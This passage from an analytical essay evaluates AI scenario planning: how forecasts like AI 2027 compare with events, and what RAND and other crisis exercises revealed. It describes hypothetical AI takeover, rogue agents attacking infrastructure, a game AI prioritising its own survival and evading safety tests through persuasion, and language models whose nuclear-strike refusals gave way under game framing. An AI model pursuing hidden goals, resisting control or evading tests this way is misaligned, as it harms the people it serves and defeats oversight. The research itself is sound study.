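The measured effect of scenarios also depends on the form of the question. Someone who gives a range for next year's profits can account for new possibilities only by widening the range, which looks like a healthy loss of confidence. If the question instead asks for a separate probability for each of six outcomes, the person can raise all six, even if the total then exceeds 100%. The same change of mind would count as an improvement in Schoemaker's experiment and as an error in Tetlock's.

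Organisers can guard against the error with little effort by collecting probabilities before and after the exercise, including "none of these" among the outcomes, and requiring the total to be 100 per cent both times. They should also describe the dull futures in as much detail as the dramatic ones. If participants still raise their probability of a surprising outcome from 5 to 30 per cent, they will at least have decided which other outcomes became less likely.

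### Pairing scenarios with scored questions

In the Foreign Affairs article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. After writing their scenarios, planners would identify possible events in the next year or two that would suggest which future was approaching, and turn each event into a question that forecasters could answer with a probability. Policymakers would then watch how the probabilities changed. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), researchers hoped this would prepare leaders for rare shocks and help them decide which preparations to make first.

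Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a slide deck on the method, contrasts "Will I fall in love?" with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" The precise question is easy to score but misses much of what the vague one was about, so planners use a cluster of questions for each scenario. For a future in which AI automates its own research, the cluster might cover how many engineers the leading developers hire, how much computing power they devote to experiments and how often they release new models.

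Scoring can check the forecasters' part of the method sooner than the planners' part. Suppose planners give automated research by 2030 a 40 per cent chance if some event happens next year and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. If forecasters give the event a 30 per cent chance, the chance of automated research is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10, or 19 per cent. If they raise the event's chance to 60 per cent, the chance of automated research is 28 per cent. Anyone can score the forecasters on the event after a year, but the planners' estimates of 40 and 10 per cent are judgements that nobody can score until 2030.

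Forecasters do much worse over long periods, which is one reason to ask about early signs instead. Tetlock told a class for Edge (2015) that hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance at five years, though he still thought people should look for early indicators of scenarios. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) studied questions from 1988 and 1997 that became fully resolvable only in 2022. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. The researchers also calculated how the experts would have scored in other histories, which showed that a score over 25 years can depend heavily on one event. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated that advantage.

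The RAND Forecasting Initiative has worked with Metaculus to develop the idea into a five-step procedure. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* applies it to how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. Planners look for drivers that are both important and uncertain, as they do when choosing axes for a grid, and base the forecasting questions on them. The paper illustrates the method but does not test it. A test would give some teams only scenarios, some only forecasts and some both, and then compare their decisions.

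Evidence for the combination therefore comes mainly from tests of its parts, and it is much stronger for scored forecasting over a few months than for scenarios. Some of the enthusiasm also comes from people with a commercial interest. Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment, whose *A Better Crystal Ball* quotes the promise of "shrewd bets about tomorrow, today" directly above an invitation to book a consultation.

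### From students to officials

The effect of added causes is the finding most likely to apply to officials deciding on AI, because it appeared among both students and professional forecasters, and because official briefings contain many causal stories. An official who reads a detailed account of a model escaping through a cloud company will probably overestimate how likely that route is, and may overlook less dramatic ones.

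The benefits are harder to generalise to officials. Students had nothing at stake, and the transport experts were not accountable for their recommendations. Officials have superiors, budgets and earlier public statements to defend, and they usually decide in groups. They may also already hold strong views. At the port, experts who had been completely certain of a judgement changed it only 37 per cent of the time after one scenario, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. An exercise may therefore have the least effect on the people whose views its sponsor most wants to challenge. But a single workshop may understate the effect of regular practice, and Phadnis and his co-authors acknowledge that they tested only one-time use.

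Ports and railways are also easier to judge than AI policy. The experts could use their long experience to judge whether a railway would be useful in a given future. Few officials have comparable experience of licensing AI models, so a vivid scenario might influence them more, for better or worse.

A government could find out by running its own trial. It might assign officials at random to a scenario workshop or to an equally long session on past cases and probabilities, then ask both groups to choose between the same AI policies. If each official gave one answer, researchers would need about 170 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift as large as the one at the federal agency, from 65 to 50 per cent. Few governments have 340 senior people working on AI, so several would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

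## How AI scenarios have compared with events

Experiments can show how a scenario affects readers' judgement, but not whether the scenario was accurate. Three works on AI are now old enough to be checked at least partly against events. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account that ran to 2026. He and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for 2030, which it replaced in June 2026.

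### Kokotajlo's account of 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In his account, companies sell entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022. Excitement peaks in 2023, when training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024 the models stop growing, and the United States and China fight over chips. By 2025 developers care less about size than about letting models run for longer. They arrange models in what he called "bureaucracies", where one model calls on another or reviews its work. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

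Daniel Kokotajlo expected events to diverge quickly from his scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, but they stayed fairly close to it. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a forum post, grades 35 claims from the scenario's first three years.

| Year | Fully correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

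(The post's own totals for the last two columns are each one lower than its rows add up to.)

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024, an expected decline because each year's predictions build on those for the year before. The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. The claims also vary greatly in how specific they are. "The hype is building" in 2022 counts as much as an estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A reader of the post pointed out that one model trained that year used about 3 × 10²⁵, which is close to the estimate.

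Kokotajlo discussed his failed predictions with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also expected AI-written propaganda to help split the internet into separate ideological territories, and he now says he basically got this wrong. But he adds that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Without a way to measure the effect, the propaganda forecast is hard to grade even though its date has passed.

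His prediction about assistants was right about the outcome but wrong about how developers would achieve it. He expected them to produce capable agents by training language models on games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy. Instead, they used tasks in coding, mathematics and web research. A Diplomacy program did reach a high standard in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, but it didn't lead to general assistants. A planner who had used success at Diplomacy as a signpost for assistants would have been badly misled.

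### AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which sells impressive but unreliable agents in 2025. By early 2026 its models are automating much of its coding. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects into one national effort, and in early 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of its best engineers faster and more cheaply. The company uses it to build better AI researchers, which produce superintelligence by about the end of the year.

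The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027, when evidence leaks that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers' intentions. A small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, they keep using it because China is close behind, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they return to designs whose reasoning people can monitor, and humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world.

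Kokotajlo and Lifland presented the scenario as highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. When they began writing, its pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date he thought was equally likely to be too early or too late.

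### METR's time horizons

The authors relied heavily on data from METR, an American research organisation that measures how long a task an AI model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 per cent when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter. If *k* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of three.

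METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50 per cent horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By February 2026 the best model had reached about 12 hours. METR's January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimates a doubling time of four to four and a half months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach 96 hours in a year if it doubled every four months, and 192 hours if it doubled every three.

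METR may not be able to tell which is right. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At the pace of AI 2027, the 80 per cent horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, so the best measure for testing the scenario is unreliable in the range where its predictions become most dramatic.

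### How the authors arrived at 65 per cent

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It gave each measure a "pace of progress", where 1 means the measure moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
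| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the next American company, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on the software test was 72 per cent when the scenario began. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of that. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The result for time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. The 80 per cent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which was drawn incorrectly.

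The forecasters compared 15 of their scenario's numerical predictions with events, seven of them about computing power. Progress was 75 per cent of the predicted pace by the mean of all 15, and 84 per cent by the median. They preferred to group the predictions by category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave 58 to 66 per cent, which they rounded to "roughly 65%". Grouping was sensible, since they were mainly unsure how capable a given amount of computing would make AI, and it made their scenario look worse. But they chose the measures, the categories and the method of averaging themselves, and the choice of method affects the dates. In the scenario, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027. It would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65 per cent of the pace, and from spring 2027 to mid-2028 at 84 per cent.

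Part of the low score comes from a starting estimate that was too high. AI 2027 estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI software research in early 2025. METR then published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and the authors lowered their estimate. Suppose the scenario had started with a speed-up of 1.3 and predicted 1.5 by the end of the year, while the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The speed-up would have grown by 0.2, as predicted, but a grader comparing the final 1.3 with the original starting point would record no progress. One of the authors gave this as the main reason their score for the speed-up was only 17 per cent, in a reply to an outside assessment in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

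In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, with 75 per cent as its central figure. The increase from its earlier estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where it had done badly. It makes sense to drop predictions whose dates have passed, but the two estimates are not directly comparable. The biggest numerical miss was public interest in AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the project used. The project wondered whether it should have picked a different measure.

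The authors also graded the parts of the story that had no numbers. They judged most of the claims about 2025 accurate, though they admitted that some were already true when written. They rated the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", lower because they saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as OpenBrain is by then in the story, since neither was yet secure against current AI agents.

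Using a single percentage assumes that events will happen in the predicted order, only more slowly. The separate results suggest that the order could also change, because capabilities may advance at nearly the predicted pace while China's government and corporate security lag well behind. An official who simply added a year to every date in AI 2027 would miss any change in order.

### Objections to the timeline model

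The scenario's dates came partly from a model that extrapolated time horizons until AI could replace OpenBrain's engineers. Critics objected most to its assumption that each doubling might take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its value today.

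This makes the result insensitive to the data. Going from 15 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings, or about 34 months at this accelerating pace. If today's models were a thousand times worse, they would need ten more doublings, which would add only about seven months, compared with 45 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. The pseudonymous blogger titotal published the best-known version of this objection in June 2025.

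The authors have a reasonable argument for some acceleration. An AI that could fully replace an engineer might be able to finish a task of any length, so its horizon might be infinite. But this argument doesn't establish how soon growth in the horizon would speed up. The authors have since acknowledged that the disagreement about acceleration and the difficulty of saying what horizon would be enough are "huge weaknesses" of the method.

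Some contributors didn't accept the forecast's dates even at the time. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote it, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Lifland's version of the model gave December 2028, more than 18 months later than the date in the story, but he expected 2030 because he suspected the model contained errors he hadn't found.

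A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 model with an earlier one by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was nearer 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3.7 at the first rate and 243 at the second, so an error in this one number can make a model fail even if almost everything else in it is right.

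The forecasters corrected errors and later built a new model. Since August 2026 it has combined three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding: time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the last. In its simplest form, this method subtracts 1 from the speed-up factor and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so automation would come in spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.2, near the top of what METR's later study found, automation comes a year later. If instead the doubling time is ten months, it comes in early 2030.

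The new method is less likely to reach infinity simply because of its assumptions, but it relies on more subjective data. In surveys, Anthropic staff estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April, and people may well overestimate how much their own tools help them. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers a reason for more confidence. However, the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

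Their forecast dates also moved later during 2025. Early in 2026, their date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the forecasters also specified that their dates assume progress goes as fast as technically possible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score, because a late arrival will no longer count against them if a government slows development.

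### Two editions of the British scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, which cut 32 combinations of five uncertainties to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office published the resulting scenarios in April 2025, when they were already well over a year old. Government departments have used them to test policies. The office then published a new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in 2026.

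The new edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, displacement of workers, and global cooperation. An annex describes how the scenarios differ from the earlier ones.

| New scenario | The world in 2030 | Closest earlier scenario | Changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and few firms have adopted AI in depth | AI Disappoints | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
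| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but freely available models have nearly caught up and misuse is widespread | AI Wild West | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people still direct it and the economy booms | None | New |
| Transformation Economy | AI is about as capable, but replaces many workers while profits go abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
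| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and has hidden goals | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

(Slow Burn's score for access also rose from 1, to 2 according to the annex and to 3 according to the scenario itself.)

The assumption that AI might disappoint now looks the least plausible. The annex calls this unlikely, because companies could still find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. Even in Slow Burn, the scenario most pessimistic about the technology, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answers. The office also cites events since 2023, including the rise of agents, China's lead in openly available models, and less emphasis on safety in US policy.

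Other changes corrected the first edition's reasoning. Widespread job losses require firms to adopt AI widely, so the first edition should not have given AI Disrupts the Workforce an adoption score of 3. The office also separated job losses from adoption, because a country can use AI heavily without many people losing their jobs. Augmented Growth, a scenario that depends on this distinction, replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose main themes moved to Take-Off.

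The scores aren't comparable across editions because each one gives a position within the range that looked plausible at the time, and that range has moved. In the new edition, a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 doesn't mean that the office now expects weaker AI.

The office attached no probabilities to its five scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of several, so almost nothing could prove any one of them wrong. Readers can still check whether events stay within the range the scenarios cover. The first edition's range held for about three years before its lower end needed replacing. The new edition's scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, so, as the office acknowledges, none describes very capable AI that most organisations hardly use. An official planning retraining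 for displaced workers would want to test that case.

None of these works described in advance an incident quite like those of 2026, when AI agents reached outside systems. However, AI 2027 and the British scenarios did treat skilled hacking and loss of control as serious dangers.

### How much to conclude from a good score

People talk about *What 2026 looks like* because it turned out well. If 200 people each write a scenario, and each has a 2 per cent chance of matching events closely by luck, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded many people's claims, includes several clear failures, such as a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance of an AI model solving one of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems that year. The best argument against luck is that hardly anyone besides Kokotajlo wrote anything so detailed in 2021. *AI 2027*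 is a fairer test of his ability because readers knew about it before its dates arrived.

AI 2027 overestimated test scores, as other forecasters commonly did, but it predicted revenue better than most. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the average respondent expected a score of 88 per cent on the same software test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that these forecasters generally overestimated benchmark scores. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

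Outside graders would remove one source of doubt. AI 2027's self-assessment includes its calculations, so others can repeat them with different weights, but the claims to count were chosen after the fact. Independent grading has limits too. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outside scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, rates three claims on track and one wrong, and leaves four open or too early to judge. The open ones include the intelligence explosion and superintelligence, which are why most people read the essay. Similarly, AI 2027's two endings depend on whether a model secretly has the wrong goals, which the 65 per cent figure does not measure.

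Sceptics' forecasts can be just as vague. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which argues against *AI 2027*, forecasts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027. Putting this on record deserves credit, but people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about what counts as scary.

*AI as Social Technology* argues that speculative writing about AGI is more likely to lead clever people astray than to guide public action. Scenarios can mislead readers who mistake one vivid path for the likely one, and a high grade for accuracy makes that mistake more tempting. But writing a scenario can also raise questions that nobody had asked, and these can be worth asking whether or not the scenario answers them correctly. Kokotajlo says he only began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings and place in the world when his story reached that point.

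A scenario can be useful for preparation even if its predictions are wrong. If AI 2027 persuades a company to protect its models from Chinese spies, the protection is worth having whether or not a theft occurs in early 2027. But the pace of events still matters when preparation is slow. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. If events moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, and at 90 per cent, after 26. A 30-month security programme started on publication day would be ready in time at the slower pace but four months late at the faster one.

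## What exercises about AI crises have shown

In an exercise, participants make the decisions that a written scenario makes for its characters, and the organisers watch what they try and what gets in their way. The AI Futures Project turned AI 2027 into a game of this kind, and RAND has written several crises for its own exercises. Intelligence Rising, an older game, has the longest published record of the three.

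### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe Intelligence Rising as a strategic simulation game. Its players act out an AI development race between the United States and China, and between companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It grew out of a role-playing game that its designers had tried at more than 30 events by 2020.

Each team plays a government or a company with its own aims. In every turn the teams choose policies, bargain with one another and divide their research effort across a "technology tree", a chart in which some technologies unlock others. They can keep some actions secret, so a team may not know how close a rival is to transformative AI. Facilitators roll dice to decide whether research succeeds, and use their judgement when players try something the rules don't cover. Afterwards everyone discusses what happened and why.

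When an exercise uses dice, its designer decides which rolls count as a success. Suppose transformative AI requires three breakthroughs in sequence, a team can attempt one per turn, and the game lasts six turns (all invented figures). If a roll of 4 or more on a six-sided die succeeds, the team develops transformative AI in 66 per cent of games. If success requires a 5 or a 6, it does so in only 32 per cent. The designer can roughly halve the chance of transformative AI by changing one number, and the players may never learn that the number was a guess.

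The designers and their colleagues drew their lessons from facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Races between teams tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators also concluded that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

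Forty-three games are enough for a facilitator to see a pattern more than once. But the races are weak evidence of how people would behave outside the game, because the organisers divided the players into rival teams and gave them a technology to race for. The agreements are more informative, since players had to decide for themselves whether to negotiate. Facilitators are also likely to remember games that ended dramatically, and they made many of the rulings that shaped those endings. In a stricter study, the researchers would have written down their questions before the first game, and someone who hadn't run the games would have coded the results.

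### RAND's simulated cabinet meetings

RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Ten to 16 people spend two hours as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. They then receive a second briefing, usually with worse news, and discuss their recommendations again.

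*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of an exercise about one such crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories.

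Players most wanted to know who was responsible, because their best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to move forces to deter action against Taiwan, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

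In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The runs also revealed practical gaps, though not every group noticed the same ones.

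| What players raised | Runs in which they raised it |
|---|---|
| The government needs a way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure | 4 of 4 |
| Washington needs international cooperation, including with China, against a rogue AI | 4 of 4 |
| Officials need a plan for what to tell the public | 2 of 4 |
| Built-in shutdown switches raise security and civil-rights concerns | 2 of 4 |
| The agents may have compromised the phones and networks needed for a response | 1 of 4 |

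The first gap matters for the House bill, because its emergency order goes to the company behind a model. The players in this exercise also needed to reach the owners of robots, water plants and power systems, some of which came from foreign manufacturers. Someone drafting a bill could learn this from one run of the exercise, even if the attack in it is unlikely.

The last row is a good reason to run an exercise more than once. If each group has a 25 per cent chance of noticing a particular problem, the chance that at least one group notices it is 68 per cent with four independent groups and 94 per cent with ten. Since finding a problem depends more on one player noticing it than on the players agreeing, organisers should invite people with different experience and record ideas that only one of them had.

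The choice of players makes the agreement across the four runs less impressive. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth run's players were all officials, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. RAND chose the analysts for their knowledge of AI and its security implications, so many of them had probably read the same work on rogue agents.

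The format also leaves out some of the delays of a real crisis. The decision-makers are all in the same meeting, the briefing is ready, and no lawyer has to find the statute that permits an order. To measure how long a shutdown would take, organisers would have to put players in separate offices, make them use their real communication systems, and start the clock before anyone knew there was an emergency. Players in RAND's exercises can report that they lack a channel to Beijing, but they don't find out how many hours it would take to open one.

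### The race version

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND crisis exercise. Players first learn that the Chinese leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks Washington for help.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players' recommendations depended heavily on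 what they meant by AGI and whether they believed the company's claim.

Taken alone, Robot Insurgency might suggest that American officials would seek China's help in an AI crisis, while Two Moonshots might suggest the opposite. The participants differed, but so did the information they received. In Robot Insurgency a rogue AI has attacked everyone, and in Two Moonshots Beijing has entered a race. Neither result is a forecast of American policy towards China, but together they suggest that the first briefing in a real crisis could strongly influence whether officials regard China as a partner or an enemy.

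Girven, a member of RAND's team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours in the first year. The aim of the exercises was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND now says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of them. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list better monitoring of biological threats and stronger intelligence work among the capabilities that players' discussions suggested.

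Governments have helped organise such exercises as well as sending players. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day session with a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start work at once on the most challenging scenarios but describes its findings as preliminary. In April that year, participants at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington worked through crises about AI and conflict in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise.

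### The AI Futures Project's game

RAND's players respond to events, whereas players in the AI Futures Project's game can try to steer them. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the president, another the White House chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, which became more capable at the pace set out in AI 2027. Each half-hour round covered a few months.

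Adler began by rolling dice to find out what his character wanted. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. The other players would have to infer this from its behaviour. Adler also pointed out that no rule can change the fact that he isn't superintelligent, so his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be.

Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for one session, describes a facilitator called "Reality" who plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions. The facilitator rolls dice only when the result is "genuinely uncertain", and so must decide whether an action's outcome is uncertain and, if it is, how uncertain. Two facilitators with different views of AI could settle the same action quite differently.

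One person played two variants of the game. In one, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and humanity won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

China had little leverage in the second game. American companies had more computing power, so the United States would have lost its lead by pausing, and China had little to offer in return. The United States had been in a much stronger position in the first game, where partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose it and wouldn't back a Chinese counterproposal. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more aggressively in the second game, but that game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to do so, and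 an earlier start might have led to a different result.

The same player was struck that an AI could take control through persuasion before it was superhuman at persuading people. Every important character had come to rely on AI advisers, and the AI exploited disputes among the humans. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they were designed to detect flagrantly bad behaviour, which this AI avoided. But the player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. If the umpire had ruled that most attempts at persuasion failed, the lesson might have been about something else, such as the security of data centres.

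One surprise relied less on such rulings. After missile strikes destroyed many data centres, Taiwan became much more important because each month of its chip production made up a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. A military planner could check this simple arithmetic without the game and consider whether an attack on data centres would also make an attack on Taiwan more likely.

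### Language models as players

Human players are expensive, and senior officials rarely have a free afternoon. Language models can play hundreds of games overnight, so researchers have asked whether the models could replace people.

The early studies used models that are now obsolete. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which a single model played all eight fictional countries over 14 turns. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. When the models also simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated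 members got on implausibly well. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Newer models are still not reliably cautious. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in to its opponent.

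*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether the language of the prompt changes a model's choice. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium". In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). The researchers kept the earlier rounds the same, so that any difference in the tenth round would come from the language. Several of the nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

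That design works well for studying the effect of language, but it would be a poor way to estimate how readily a model would start a nuclear war. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and it destroys Beta and wins if it launches them, so a player who cares only about winning has every reason to launch. The researchers' broader point about framing is more troubling for anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for officials, because a model that refuses to discuss a strike but orders one in a game has no single attitude to nuclear weapons that an exercise could measure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

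Language models therefore can't yet replace human players where the purpose is to learn how officials would behave. The harmony that Lamparth and colleagues observed is a particular problem because many crisis exercises are valuable for exposing disagreements between departments. But models could help designers test the rules. If moving the start of a game by six months reverses the result in hundreds of automated runs, the designers should check whether it also does so with human players. Studies of how models play are also useful if governments intend to take advice from models.

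### When the rules produce the lesson

Organisers often report that some outcome occurred in most of their games, and readers may take that share as a probability. The AI Futures game shows why they shouldn't. Let *m* be the chance that the dice give the AI bad goals. Suppose it takes over in 80 per cent of games when its goals are bad and 10 per cent when they are good. The overall share of takeovers is then

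0.8*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*).

The AI takes over in 59 per cent of games if the designers set *m* at 0.7 and in 24 per cent if they set it at 0.2, even though every player behaves the same way. Running a thousand games would estimate one of these figures very precisely but wouldn't show which value of *m* is right. Players' actions after the dice have set the AI's goals are more informative. For example, organisers could compare how often safety teams detect an AI with bad goals when companies share their test results and when they don't.

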